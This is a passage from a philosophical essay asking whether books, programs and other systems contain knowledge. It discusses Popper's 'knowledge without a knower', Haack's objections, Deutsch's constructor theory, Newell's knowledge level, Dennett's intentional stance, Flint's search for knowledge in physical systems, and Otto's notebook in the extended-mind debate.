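A conduit theorist could agree so far, but Popper also claims that traditional epistemology, from Locke to Russell, is irrelevant to scientific knowledge because it studies only the subjective sense. He points out that scientists often don't claim to know their theories, or even to believe them. They try to understand a theory, derive it from another one, think of alternatives and propose tests. They can criticise a theory without doubting it, and vice versa. If this is right, the farm book's lack of beliefs doesn't prevent it from containing scientific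 knowledge, because such knowledge doesn't require belief.

### Logarithm tables that nobody reads

Popper thinks people resist his view because they feel that a book without a reader is just paper with black spots on it. He replies that a wasps' nest is still a wasps' nest after the wasps have deserted it, and that a bird's nest is a bird's nest even if no bird ever lived in it.

Popper's main example is a series of books of logarithms that a computer calculates and prints, perhaps to 50 decimal places. Libraries receive the books but find them too cumbersome to use. Years go by before anyone opens them, and nobody ever looks at many of the figures. Popper says each figure still contains objective knowledge.

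The logarithm of 7,919 begins 3.89867, but the programmer at one end of the conduit need not have known the later digits, and no reader at the other end has learned them. A conduit theorist can point out that the programmer knew the method of calculation, but, as with Lovelace's engine, knowing the method doesn't mean knowing the results.

Popper says a book must be something that somebody could understand, at least in principle, but it doesn't need a thinking author or an actual reader. If the human race died out and visitors from space found the logarithm tables, they might decipher them, and for Popper that possibility is enough. What kind of possibility this is matters a great deal to the reader-relative view. Popper also counts the possibility of being misunderstood, so readers wouldn't have to get the book right.

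Popper therefore concludes that books *contain* knowledge, but not that they know anything, since he reserves "I know" for the second world and calls objective knowledge "knowledge without a knower". Anyone who cites him to show that a library or a database knows things has misread him.

Popper's conclusion is still surprisingly broad. He says that almost every book contains objective knowledge, "true or false, useful or useless". By this standard, the farmer's page would still contain objective knowledge if he had misread his rope and written 13 metres. Popper includes false claims because he thinks most scientific theories are mistaken, and a mistaken theory can still raise good problems and lead to a better one. But most people would call the wrong depth an error rather than knowledge.

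Popper says that it is "of no interest" whether he is entitled to use the word "knowledge" for what the tables contain. That is reasonable if the aim is to show that theories and arguments are worth studying in their own right. But it doesn't help much in deciding whether a book contains *knowledge*, because someone who thinks that books contain only information can accept everything else he says about the tables. A more cautious defender of the objective-content view could use the word only for true contents that a person or machine arrived at reliably, which would include the correct logarithms but not the 13.

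### Destroying the libraries

Popper supports the existence of the third world with two thought experiments. In the first, people lose all their machines and tools, and everything they have learned about them, including how to use them. The libraries survive, and so does the capacity to learn from them. After much suffering, he thinks, civilisation might get going again. In the second, people lose the libraries too, so their remaining capacity to learn from books is useless, and civilisation does not re-emerge for many millennia.

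These verdicts are plausible, but the contrast between them doesn't yet show that libraries contain knowledge, because something can be necessary for rebuilding a civilisation without being knowledge of how to rebuild it. Recovery would also take far longer if all the metal ore in the world vanished, and ore isn't knowledge.

A comparison can strengthen the argument. Suppose the libraries survive, but someone has shuffled the letters in every book. The survivors have the same amount of paper and ink, but they learn nothing. Now suppose the books are all in French rather than English, and the survivors read French. The letters on the page are different, but the survivors can still learn to build the same machines. What helps them must therefore be what the English and French books have in common, which is what Popper means by content, rather than the paper or the particular words. Ore fails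 this test because its usefulness depends only on what it is made of.

In both of Popper's experiments, however, people keep the capacity to learn from books. He says that they lose *all* their subjective learning, but this can't be quite right. Someone who can follow the instruction "heat the ore with charcoal" must have learned English and have learned roughly what charcoal is. So the first experiment doesn't test what objective knowledge can do on its own. Testing how much depends on the readers would require a third experiment, in which the libraries survive but people lose the capacity to learn from them.

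| | People can learn from books | People cannot learn from books |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries survive | Civilisation may recover after much suffering | No help from the libraries unless someone regains the capacity |
| Libraries destroyed | No recovery for many millennia | No recovery for many millennia |

The outcome of the third experiment depends on how much people have lost. If they forget how to read but still speak English, the books are in an unknown script for a language they know, and a patient person could try to decipher it, perhaps starting by counting neighbouring letters as Markov did. If they have lost English too, the task is far harder, though illustrated dictionaries and manuals might give them a start. In the most extreme case, they can no longer treat marks as signs of anything, so the libraries are useless to them and shuffling all the letters would leave no one worse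 off.

The extreme case shows that libraries do nothing for civilisation by themselves. Popper compares two situations that differ only in whether there are libraries, and finds that libraries matter. The first and third experiments differ only in whether people can read, so by the same reasoning, readers matter too. Neither comparison shows whether the knowledge was in the books all along or came into existence when people read them.

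Popper would say that the books still contain knowledge in the extreme case, because visitors from space could decipher them. That follows from his criterion, but he can't support it by appealing to the recovery of civilisation, because nobody recovers. A defender of the use view will say that knowledge has to do something for somebody, so the books in this case contain none.

The milder cases are more awkward for the conduit view. Suppose that for two hundred years nobody can read or remembers how to make steel. Then someone deciphers the script, and within a few decades people are making steel by a process set out in an old manual. The content of the manual explains why they learned to make steel in particular, which the ability to read doesn't explain. A conduit theorist can still call this content information, as with the farm book, but it would be odd to deny that it was there before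 anyone deciphered it.

### Haack's case for the knowing subject

In *Epistemology with a Knowing Subject*, the philosopher Susan Haack (1979) objects to leaving the knower out. She starts from *fallibilism*, roughly the view that people can always be mistaken, though this doesn't mean they know nothing. Popper was a fallibilist. Haack argues that fallibilism is about people's liability to error, so a fallibilist theory of knowledge has to give people a central place.

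Migotti (2018), in *From Fallibilism to Foundherentism*, explains why Haack thinks one can't state fallibilism in terms of contents alone. Fallibilists mean that a *person* can be wrong even about a necessary truth, as when a tired student believes that the logarithm of 100 to base 10 is 3. The claim "any proposition might be false" doesn't capture this, and on either reading of "might" it has a consequence that fallibilists don't want. If "might" means that the falsehood is logically possible, the claim rules out necessary truths, such as those in Popper's logarithm tables, where the logarithm of 100 could not have been anything but 2. If "might" means "for all we know", the claim implies that nobody knows anything.

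Haack finds a similar problem in Popper's account of what makes a theory scientific. According to Migotti, she identifies two versions of it. In the formal version, which concerns only what the theory says, a theory is scientific if it is universal in form and a report of some observable event could contradict it. In the methodological version, scientists must test their conjectures severely and reject the ones that fail, rather than rescue them with ad hoc changes. A theory can therefore meet the formal version but fail the methodological one if its supporters treat it as dogma. Haack thinks that Popper ultimately prefers the methodological version, whose rules only people can follow.

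Haack (2019), in *Personal or Impersonal Knowledge?*, written in 1980, adds that Popper has to explain scientists' mistakes, and how they learn from their predecessors, purely in terms of the theories and problems in his third world. She believes he fails to do this. Parusniková (2016), in *The Devaluation of the Subject in Popper's Theory of World 3*, argues that Popper never reconciled the autonomy of knowledge with the creative role of the people who criticise it. She thinks his effort to remove the knowing subject weakened the most interesting part of his philosophy, its emphasis on criticism.

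A Popperian can reply that Popper never left people out of his account. He describes the mind as the link between the first world and the third, and says that the give and take between people and their work matters most. Panafidina (2024) defends him this way in *The Mind-Body Problem and World 3*, arguing that the third world affects the physical world only through minds. For example, an engineer has to grasp a theory before anyone can use it to build a bridge.

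This reply answers the charge that Popper forgot about people, but accepting it means conceding much of what Haack wanted. If theories affect the world only when people grasp them, how people grasp or misunderstand them is surely relevant to the growth of scientific knowledge. Popper's claim that the traditional study of knowers is irrelevant therefore looks much too strong.

A Popperian could also resist the argument from fallibilism by saying that any process that produces or copies texts can make errors, whether or not it involves a knower. A computer that prints logarithms can make errors, and so can a clerk who copies them without understanding them. I think this is right about misprints, but fallibilism, as Migotti explains, is also a recommendation to be willing to revise one's beliefs when the evidence goes against them, and that recommendation cannot apply to a table of logarithms.

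Yet the claim that books contain knowledge doesn't depend on any of this. Haack herself distinguishes knowledge in the "state" sense from knowledge in the "content" sense, and she complains that Popper refuses to take any interest in the first. One can agree with her that epistemology needs knowers and still hold that an unread table contains knowledge in the content sense. She has a good case against Popper's account of science, but it does little to undermine his account of the tables.

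A separate dispute concerns contents that nobody has discovered or written down. Panafidina reports the philosopher Volker Gadenne's objection that Popper treats such contents as though they could create new problems by themselves, when only people are creative. She answers that undiscovered contents are logical possibilities that a person could discover. Her answer is sensible, but it means that these contents are not yet in any library, unlike the unread logarithms, which are already written down.

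### Deutsch and Marletto on information that preserves itself

Popper's criterion does not distinguish a page that gives the right depth of the well from one that gives the wrong depth, since both are equally easy to understand. The physicist David Deutsch keeps the idea of knowledge without a knower but adds a requirement. His *Constructor Theory* (2012) defines knowledge as information which, once it has a physical form in a suitable environment, tends to cause itself to keep that form. Such information survives criticism, testing and random noise.

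Constructor theory is a proposal to express the laws of physics as statements about which transformations are possible, which are impossible, and why. A *constructor* is something that can cause a transformation and remain able to cause it again, as a catalyst or a robot does, at least approximately. *Constructor Theory of Life* (Marletto, 2014) also defines information in terms of possible transformations, without mentioning a reader. Information requires a set of states that can be copied and changed into one another. A written digit carries information because it could have been any other digit and because it can be copied, whichever digit it is.

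Deutsch uses the ship of Theseus to argue that information can itself be a constructor. The Athenians preserved the ship as a monument, replacing each plank as it decayed. To keep the ship the same shape, they needed a plan, perhaps on a scroll. They had to look after the scroll too, and pass on the idea that the ship was worth preserving. After a few centuries, the planks and the Athenians themselves had all been replaced. Only the information in the scroll and in the Athenians' ideas had lasted, so he says this information comes closest to being the constructor. Readers who dislike the idea of an abstraction causing things can take him to mean that the information codes for the repairs.

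In a magazine article, Deutsch and Marletto (2014) give a more modern example, the program that controls an automated car factory. Unlike the farm book, the program can work without anyone reading it, but it still needs the factory. Similarly, Marletto stresses that a gene, unlike a whole self-reproducing cell, depends on a copying mechanism outside itself. When she and Deutsch talk of information preserving itself, they mean that it does so with the help of its surroundings.

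The case of genes shows what the definition requires. Consider a gene that a fish needs to grow working eyes. To keep the arithmetic simple, give each fish one copy of it, and suppose that one copy in a thousand goes wrong in each generation and that no broken copy ever mends itself. In a sunlit river, fish with the broken version leave 10% fewer offspring. If *p* is the share of fish with the working gene and *q* the share with the broken one, the share with the working gene in the next generation is

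*p*′ = *p*(1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.1*q*).

The share stops changing when the two brackets are equal, at *q* = 0.001/0.1, or 0.01. So about 99% of the fish keep the working gene for as long as the river stays the same. If the fish then move to a dark cave, sight gives them no advantage. The copying is as accurate as before, but nothing removes the errors. After 1,000 generations only about 37% of the fish have the working gene (0.999 to the power of 1,000), and after 5,000 generations fewer than 1% do.

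The gene persists in the river because of what it does, but in the cave it lasts only until copying errors destroy it. By Deutsch's definition, the same gene therefore counts as knowledge in the river but not in the cave, unless only a river counts as a suitable environment.

The farm book can pass the same test if the granddaughter's family uses the well and buys rope according to the entry. If the entry is 31 metres, the bucket reaches the water, and when the old book falls apart someone copies the figure into a new one. If the entry is 13 metres, the bucket stops short of the water, and someone soon corrects the book. The true figure is therefore more likely to survive than the false one. In a book that stays closed on the shelf, an entry of 13 lasts as long as an entry of 31. A defender of Deutsch has to say that the closed book contains knowledge because of what would happen to the entry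 in a household like this one.

### False texts that people keep copying

Some false texts survive very well, such as a chain letter that promises bad luck to anyone who fails to send out five copies. If one reader in four obeys, each letter leads to 1.25 new letters on average, and a hundred letters become about 930 after ten rounds. The threat is false, but people copy the letter because of it and would stop if someone deleted it.

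Printers might reproduce a misprint in a popular set of logarithm tables for a century, but they would have reproduced the correct digit just as faithfully. The misprint survives because of the rest of the table and does nothing to preserve itself, so Deutsch's definition doesn't count it as knowledge. The chain letter, however, does preserve itself, so it seems to satisfy the definition.

The letter would die out among people who checked whether the bad luck ever came, so one could answer that it isn't knowledge, because knowledge has to survive criticism and testing. But the letter thrives among people who don't check, and the eye gene, which survives in rivers, would die out in a cave. If the gene can still count as knowledge, it is hard to see why the letter can't. Requiring the environment to include good critics would exclude the letter, but genes don't face such critics. The definition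 would also no longer explain why knowledge tends to be true, because it would include critics in order to remove what is false.

A better answer is that the letter embodies knowledge of how to get people to copy letters, not knowledge about bad luck. Deutsch's treatment of the ship supports this, because he separates the fairly arbitrary information about its shape from the knowledge of how to make Athenians preserve their ideas and reject rival ones. A legend that Athens would fall if the ship rotted might have achieved this as well as any truth. This answer also fits genes, which aren't true or false in the way sentences are.

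However, it means that the knowledge a text embodies may have little to do with what the text says. A reader who believes the chain letter acquires a false belief, while a psychologist who studies its spread could learn something true about people that no sentence in the letter states. Conversely, the 50th decimal of some logarithm may be correct and yet have no effect that would lead anyone to preserve it rather than a wrong digit. Popper would call it objective knowledge, but it isn't clear that Deutsch could. Someone who wants to say that the farm book contains knowledge of the well's depth therefore can't rely only on the entry's tendency to be copied. The entry also has to be true, and the farmer must have got it by measuring the well.

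## The view that knowledge belongs to what can act on it

On the use view, information counts as knowledge only in a system that can act or reason on it. The entry in the farm book contributed to knowledge when a household bought rope according to it, which was also the only time the entry could affect its own survival. A closed book contains no knowledge, but a program might have some even if nobody ever reads what it has stored. The view has to include reasoning as well as action because an astronomer can know the mass of a star she can never affect, and use it to work out how long the star will shine.

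### Newell's knowledge level

The computer scientist Allen Newell (1980), in *The Knowledge Level*, built a theory of knowledge from how programmers talk about their programs. Engineers can describe a computer as circuits, or as symbols and operations on symbols. Newell proposed a higher level of description, which treats the system as an agent with goals, possible actions and knowledge. The only law at this level is the *principle of rationality*, under which an agent selects an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals. Newell defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent so that its behaviour follows from this principle.

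This view defines knowledge by what it does, not what it is made of. Newell infers that no object inside the agent is its knowledge. The agent has data structures and processes that work on them, and a data structure by itself is "impotent". He sums this up as representation equals knowledge plus access, where access means the processes that deliver the knowledge in a form that can guide a choice.

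A route map shows why access matters. Suppose a road runs through twenty towns, and a printed map gives the distance from each town to the next. The map has 19 figures, but there are 190 pairs of towns (20 × 19 / 2), so most of the distances a traveller might want are not on it. For example, it doesn't give the distance from the third town to the ninth, so the traveller has to work it out by adding stretches of 14, 22, 9, 31, 18 and 12 kilometres.

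Suppose a navigation program stores the same 19 figures, can add, and has the goal of getting a car to its destination without running out of fuel. The car leaves the third town for the ninth with enough fuel for 100 kilometres. An observer who knows the road can work out that the journey is 106 kilometres and predict that the program will direct the car to a filling station on the way. She doesn't need to know how the program stores the figures or what language it is written in. By Newell's definition, the program knows that the ninth town is 106 kilometres away. If another program stored the same figures but only displayed them on request, the observer's prediction would fail, and that program would lack the knowledge.

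A driver who has memorised the map can do what the navigation program does and much more. She can conclude that her son won't manage the trip by bicycle before lunch, or that a road sign giving the distance as 60 kilometres must be wrong. Newell's theory allows for this difference. He thinks one can describe even a simple component as an agent with knowledge, as long as its designer has limited its goals and surroundings.

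The printed map comes slightly closer to having knowledge under Newell's account of how programmers talk. When programmers say that a table "holds" some knowledge, they mean that some process could take the table as input and choose actions because of it. Nobody needs to have found the process yet, and it may be too slow to be useful. By this standard, the map holds the knowledge that the two towns are 106 kilometres apart, because someone could build a machine that scans the map and adds up the distances. But in Newell's theory only an agent can *have* knowledge, so the map can at most contain it. What a structure holds also depends on which processes one has in mind, which brings the theory close to the reader-relative view.

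Newell's definition of knowledge differs somewhat from what epistemologists mean by the word, because it doesn't mention truth. If the program's figures are wrong and the journey is really 80 kilometres, an observer will still best predict the program's behaviour by assuming it "knows" that the journey is 106 kilometres. Most people would call that a mistaken belief. A defender of the use view can fix this by requiring that the information be true and that the system got it reliably.

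The definition also gives agents too much knowledge. It implies that an agent knows everything that follows from the statements it knows, so a student who has just learned some axioms would know every theorem that follows from them. Newell accepts this and says that the knowledge level is only an approximation. It is good at predicting that someone who knows arithmetic can add a column of numbers, but not what someone can do with new axioms in a short time. This answer is reasonable if the aim is prediction, but less satisfying to an examiner who wants to know whether the student knows a particular theorem.

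Newell also describes a case in which knowledge doesn't determine behaviour. In Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, a man has to open one of two doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a lady he would marry. The princess who loves him knows which is which, and she is jealous of the lady. She nods towards one door, and the story ends without revealing what is behind it. From her knowledge, we can't infer which door she chose, only which she would choose if she wanted to save him and which if she preferred to see him dead. The use view should therefore treat knowledge as a capacity that guides action together with goals, not as something we can infer from a single action.

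### A thermostat's three beliefs

Basden (2001) complained in *The Knowledge Level* that people cited Newell's theory widely but seldom debated it, and that it had no coherent philosophical basis. Interpretationism could provide one, since Newell's observer also explains what a system does by ascribing mental states to it.

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy claimed that it is sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs, intentions and wants to a machine, if one does so conservatively. His simplest example was a thermostat, which he said can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. On his account, it turns on the heating because it believes the room is too cold and has the goal of keeping it comfortable. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) quotes Searle's recollection that he asked McCarthy what his thermostat believed and got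 these three beliefs as the answer. Searle thought this exaggerated the case for computers and said he admired McCarthy's courage.

McCarthy wanted to consider mental qualities one at a time, rather than ask whether a machine has a mind. He could therefore say that the thermostat has three beliefs without saying that it has feelings or any idea of what a room is. This makes the claim less absurd than it sounds, but it doesn't show that we need the beliefs to explain what the thermostat does. We can fully explain how an old-fashioned thermostat works by saying that a metal strip bends as it cools and closes a switch.

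McCarthy granted that ascribing beliefs is most useful for things whose structure we understand poorly. He used the thermostat as a simple illustration, though we can understand it without ascribing beliefs to it. But usefulness to us is a bad test of whether something has beliefs, because a thermostat would then lose its beliefs once its owner learned how it worked.

Dennett's version of interpretationism offers a better test. To take the *intentional stance* towards something is to treat it as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to want and, given its situation, what it ought to believe, then predicts that it will do what serves those wants. In *True Believers*, Dennett gives the example of a lectern. Someone could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move. But anyone could predict that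 without ascribing beliefs to it.

With people, however, even an observer who knows all the physics would miss something by not ascribing beliefs and desires. Dennett imagines Martians who could predict every movement a stockbroker makes as he decides to order 500 shares of General Motors and places the order. If they never thought of him as wanting to buy the shares, they would not see that many other movements of his fingers and vocal cords would have had the same effect on the market. Ascribing beliefs and desires shows what these different physical processes have in common. That pattern exists whether or not the observer needs it to make predictions.

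The farm book is like the lectern. It stays on the shelf whether the entry is 31 metres or 13, so the entry makes no difference to what the book does. The page reflects light differently in the two cases, but optics fully explains this.

The navigation program does better. If someone changes the fourth stretch of the journey from 31 kilometres to 13, the total falls from 106 to 88 and the program no longer directs the car to a filling station. An observer can predict this change by supposing that the program now believes the journey is 88 kilometres. The same prediction works for any program that pursues the same goal with the same figures, however it is written. This is a small example of the kind of pattern Dennett has in mind. An interpretationist could say that the program has a few beliefs about distances, or that the pattern is too limited for the word "belief" to be useful. The theory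 doesn't set a precise threshold for belief, and it may not need to.

*Language of Machines* (2007) points out that people who suspect a thermostat is broken tend to say "according to the thermostat". People also say "according to the map", though hardly anyone thinks that maps have beliefs, so the phrase doesn't seem to show that thermostats have them. It seems to be about what someone could gather from a thing, which is different from how well beliefs explain what the thing does.

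Block's conversation machine is a more serious problem for interpretationism. A visitor could explain its replies for an hour by ascribing Aunt Bertha's beliefs to it, though it only follows branches of a stored tree. An interpretationist can accept that the machine has those beliefs, which is hard to believe, or can require the explanation to fit the system's internal workings as well as its behaviour. The second option seems better, but it means that behaviour alone does not determine what a system knows. The problem matters less for actual programs, including language models, because none could be as large as Block's.

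### Flint's search for knowledge in a physical system

Newell and Dennett both start with an observer who has already picked out an agent. Alex Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, wants a definition that doesn't take agents for granted. He imagines a closed shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside, and asks what it would mean, in purely physical terms, for knowledge to be accumulating in one part of it. He asks because he wants to find out whether, for example, a robot vacuum cleaner has learned a lot about human psychology, without relying on its own answers. In a series of posts, he tries four definitions and rejects them all.

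The first definition says that knowledge accumulates in a region if the region comes to look more like its surroundings, as a chart does when sailors fill in the coastline. This works for the printed route map if it shows the towns in the right order and roughly to scale. It fails for the navigation program, because the electrical charges in a computer's memory are not laid out like a road, and for the farm book, because the figure 31 does not look like a well.

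Mutual information avoids this problem because it measures how much two things vary together, whatever they look like. Suppose someone hides an object in one of eight boxes in the container, and a computer with a camera finds it and records its position. Before anyone looks at the computer's memory, there are three bits of uncertainty about where the object is, since log₂ 8 = 3. Someone who repeated the experiment many times, moving the object each time, would find that knowing the state of the memory removes all three bits, however the computer represents the position.

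But light from the object also strikes the computer's casing and disturbs a few electrons there. If the disturbances depend on which box the object is in, the casing could in principle carry three bits too. Flint gives another example, a rock orbiting the Earth. Light from the Earth has been falling on the rock for ages, so its surface has an enormous amount of mutual information with human affairs, but it seems wrong to say that the rock has been gaining knowledge of them.

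Self-knowledge raises a different difficulty. Anything has complete mutual information with itself from the start, so on this definition a rock already knows itself perfectly. A computer that uses an electron microscope to draw a diagram of its own processor learns nothing on this definition, although it seems to be learning something.

One commenter on Flint's post, duck_master, accepts that the rock has knowledge of human affairs, because someone who examined it closely enough for long enough could recover the information. Another, TAG, asks how knowledge could ever be absent on this view. The reply is that a thing can lack knowledge of a particular fact if it has no relationship to that fact. This is consistent, but it leaves the word "knowledge" with little use. On this view, a patient would have knowledge of the dosage once light from the label had struck his body, but his doctor wants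 to know whether he understands it.

Flint next tries to exclude the rock with a definition that counts only information in a *digital abstraction layer*. This is a way of grouping a system's detailed physical states so that knowing the current group is enough to predict the next one. In a computer's memory cell, many arrangements of electrons count as "high" and many others as "low". Someone who knows which cells are high and which are low can predict what the computer will do next. DNA works similarly, with four groups instead of two. The disturbed electrons in the rock don't form such groups, so the information they carry doesn't count.

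A video recorder is the counterexample. It stores everything its camera picks up, so it has at least as much mutual information with its surroundings as a computer that turns the same pictures into a floor plan and discards them. Processing the recordings cannot add to that information, because it involves no new observations. On this definition, replacing the recordings with a floor plan therefore never adds knowledge and usually loses some, which seems wrong. Flint says he would be only mildly concerned if his robot vacuum recorded its sensor data, but much more concerned if it derived sophisticated models of psychology from it. Dretske, who thought that recognising a letter requires discarding differences between its shapes, would presumably have agreed that the recorder is missing something.

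### Swapping the bend in the road

Flint (2021) then turns to action in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*. In one of his examples, a computer searches the sky for a satellite and has only enough power to send it one message. At the start, the computer has a fair chance of finding the satellite wherever it is. As observations come in, the computer commits itself more and more to one position, and just before it transmits, its success depends entirely on the satellite being there. Knowledge makes the computer's success more sensitive to how the world is, which is surprising because people usually think knowledge makes them more adaptable.

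Flint turns the idea into a test using go-karts. One kart has a camera and plans each bend before it gets there. Just as it enters a right-hand bend, someone freezes the world and replaces the bend with a left-hand one. The kart will take this bend worse than if it had been approaching a left-hand bend all along. If it needs 14 seconds instead of its usual 9, the delay shows that it had prepared for the original bend. A second kart drives straight until it hits a wall, corrects itself and drives on. It takes, say, 20 seconds with or without the swap, so it had accumulated no knowledge of the bend.

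The test gives the right result for the video recorder. If someone fits a recorder to the second kart, the kart will store a detailed record of the track but still take 20 seconds in both cases. Unlike Newell's definition, the test also seems to exclude false beliefs. If the first kart had mistaken the right-hand bend for a left-hand one, replacing it with a left-hand bend would not have slowed the kart down.

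Flint rejects this definition using the example of a sailing ship that makes an accurate chart of a coast but sinks before anybody uses the chart or learns what is on it. No action ever depends on the chart, so by this definition there was no knowledge. Yet someone who had boarded the ship could have seen the chart being drawn, and Flint thinks it would be strange to deny that knowledge was accumulating there.

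### Replies on the sunken ship

A commenter called Pattern sees no great problem, since the ship was acquiring information and knowledge may be lost when people die. Flint agrees that knowledge was lost, but replies that if knowledge depended on the actions that follow from it, there would have been none to lose. He also anticipates the answer that the crew *could* have used the chart if the ship had survived. He would still say the ship was accumulating knowledge even if, unknown to anyone aboard, it was sailing into a storm that was certain to destroy it.

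This stronger example counts against a definition that requires actual use, but it counts less against the use view, which only requires that a system *can* act or reason on its information. A wine glass packed in foam for its whole existence is still fragile, even if it is certain never to break. Similarly, a crew who have charted a coast could find their way back along it, and a storm ahead doesn't take that ability away. One could adapt Flint's test by asking how well the crew would have done if they had turned back and found a different coast.

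The example is also misleading because the crew had seen the coast and presumably remembered some of it. A clearer case is an unmanned ship that charts the coast automatically, never uses the chart and then sinks. Nothing aboard could have acted on the chart, so on the use view the ship had no knowledge of the coast. That conclusion is less strange than the same conclusion about the crew, though Flint's point about boarding the ship still has some force.

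Charlie Steiner, commenting on Flint's post, explains that people class a map as knowledge before they have seen anyone use it because they expect someone nearby to be able to read it. A description of the map's atoms wouldn't fully capture this expectation, because it is partly about who might come along and read the map.

Another commenter on *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* points out that Flint treats the chart and the recorder differently. If the ship had knowledge because someone could board it and see the chart, then the go-kart should have had knowledge too, because someone could retrieve its recordings. The commenter thinks the real difference is how much computation someone would have to do. A chart can guide a helmsman almost at once, while hours of sensor readings need a lot of processing to reveal the shape of the track. Other contributors try to measure knowledge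 by how simple the decoder is. Flint doubts that simplicity is enough, because marks on a piece of wood that record the moon's path over many nights are very simple but don't help anyone act in the way that a textbook of Newtonian mechanics does.

The same commenter suggests making the definition relative to an agent. A chart contains knowledge of a coast that is accessible to a helmsman to the extent that he can make his steering depend on the coast's shape by looking at the chart instead of the coast. If he is doing this, he should steer differently when the chart is changed. He should also reach a village on time in a wider range of conditions with the chart than without it. Seeing the coast should help him little once he has the chart, though it would help him a lot if he had no chart. The commenter admits to a problem with a helmsman on the other side of the world, who could read the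 chart well but has no reason to steer by it unless someone also changes his goals.

John Wentworth (johnswentworth) compares information with the budget limits in economic models. His example is a medieval smith who wants to treat iron differently depending on its composition. Suppose there are two kinds of iron and two treatments. The smith could have four policies, since he can choose either treatment for each kind. If he can't tell the kinds apart, he must treat both the same way, which leaves two policies. A piece of paper marked with a different symbol for each kind makes the other two possible again.

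This shows precisely what a text can add to someone's ability to act. The paper can do little alone, since it has no iron to treat and no policies to choose from. A defender of the use view can say that the smith knows which iron he has because he uses the paper, and that the paper itself has no knowledge, even when he uses it. But some texts are so closely tied to one person's actions that the person and the text are harder to separate.

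### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) describe such a text in *The Extended Mind*. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes new information in a notebook that he takes everywhere. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the museum's address in his notebook and walks there too.

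Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, since people keep their beliefs while thinking about something else. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook. The entry helps explain what he does in the same way that Inga's memory helps explain what she does. If the notebook had listed the museum on 51st Street, he would have gone there.

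They don't think that everything a person could look up is something she believes. They mention four features of Otto's case:

- The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can get the information easily.
- He accepts it automatically when he finds it.
- He consciously accepted it at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

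They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary, because people may get some beliefs through subliminal perception, without consciously accepting them. The farm book lacks most of these features for the granddaughter. Before she opens it, she has never relied on it or accepted what is in it, so even on this theory she doesn't yet believe the well is 31 metres deep. The farmer could have been more like Otto if his memory had failed and he had checked the book every time he bought rope.

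One objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and forms a belief about the museum when he reads the entry. Clark and Chalmers reply that this adds a pointless step, since nobody explains Inga's walk by saying that she believed the address was in her memory and then consulted it. This reply is persuasive if Otto uses the notebook as smoothly as Inga uses her memory. But Otto has beliefs about his notebook, such as that it is in his coat pocket, and he has to see and read the entry, while Inga doesn't have to perceive her memories.

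Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa (2001), in *The Bounds of Cognition*, object that cognition has to involve original meaning, while the entry "53rd Street" has only derived meaning, which depends on the conventions of English speakers. Inga's memory doesn't need any such convention to be about the street. They also accuse defenders of the extended mind of a fallacy, because a process can be closely connected to someone's thinking without being part of it.

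Clark replied that derived meaning can also occur inside the head. Someone might solve a logic problem by picturing overlapping circles, which stand for overlapping classes only by convention. Adams and Aizawa answered that the mental image is about circles without any convention, and that only the imagined circles stand for classes by convention. Their answer seems right as far as it goes, but they had also conceded that it is unclear how much of a cognitive process has to involve original meaning. Otto's brain contributes plenty of original meaning when he reads, so it is hard to exclude the notebook on this ground alone. Anyone who agrees with Dennett that no meaning is original will reject the objection altogether.

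On the use view, we can also compare Otto with Inga by what each can do with the address. If Inga hears on the radio that a parade has closed 53rd Street, she may realise at once that the museum will be hard to reach. Otto could hear the same report and not realise this, because the address is in his pocket and he isn't looking at it. Clark and Chalmers could answer that Inga might also fail to make the connection, and that Otto will make it when he sets out and checks the page. Both points are true, but the address is still available to Otto for fewer purposes, which suggests that he has the belief to a lesser degree than she does.

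Even if Clark and Chalmers are completely right, only Otto believes that the museum is on 53rd Street, and the notebook has no beliefs. If the address is correct and he copied it from a reliable source, he may also know where the museum is. The notebook helps him know this in roughly the way a memory trace helps Inga, and her memory trace doesn't know where the museum is either. If Adams and Aizawa are right, Otto doesn't know the address until he reads it, and the notebook never knows it. If he leaves the notebook on a bus, the entry will be just as accurate, but it will no longer be part of what Otto knows, and whether anyone else can learn from it where the museum is will depend on who picks it up.

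## The view that knowledge in a text is relative to a reader

Suppose a tourist finds the notebook that Otto left on the bus. On the reader-relative view, the notebook contains knowledge of the museum's address for her if and only if she can read English.

One commenter on Flint's posts defended this view by arguing that "the knowledge in a book" is shorthand for what certain readers, whom the speaker has in mind but doesn't mention, could be expected to learn from it. Similarly, people call porridge healthy because it helps keep those who eat it healthy, without meaning that the porridge itself is in good health.

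In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint asked what makes an object inscribed with instructions for building advanced technology so different from an ordinary rock. The commenter thought that knowledge in an object was not a property of the object, so a search for how it is present there would probably fail. If the commenter is right, Flint was looking for the wrong thing, and a book and a person don't have knowledge in the same sense.

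Someone objected that this begs the question of what knowledge is. It does leave that question open, because it explains the knowledge in a book in terms of the knowledge that readers gain. But the account of "healthy porridge" is correct without defining health. The commenter agreed that how people represent knowledge was the more interesting problem.

One can make the view more exact by borrowing from *Knowing and Reading*, which adapts the traditional analysis of knowledge to reading. What the reader has read, together with her background knowledge, has to justify her true belief, and the belief has to result from reading in the right way. Someone whom a dull book sends to sleep may come to believe that she is sleepy, but the book didn't contain that knowledge. The reader-relative view then amounts to this:

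A text contains the knowledge that P, for readers of kind R, if and only if a reader of kind R who did not already know that P would come to know it by reading the text.

The words "who did not already know that P" are needed because, without them, the farm book would stop containing knowledge of the well's depth for the granddaughter as soon as she had read it.

### Two books about a battle

The commenter and an opponent disagreed about two books on the same battle, one a painstakingly accurate account and the other a carelessly compiled set of stories. It seems obvious that the accurate book contains more knowledge of the battle, and that this difference is objective. Anyone who thinks that knowledge is in the text will take the example as support.

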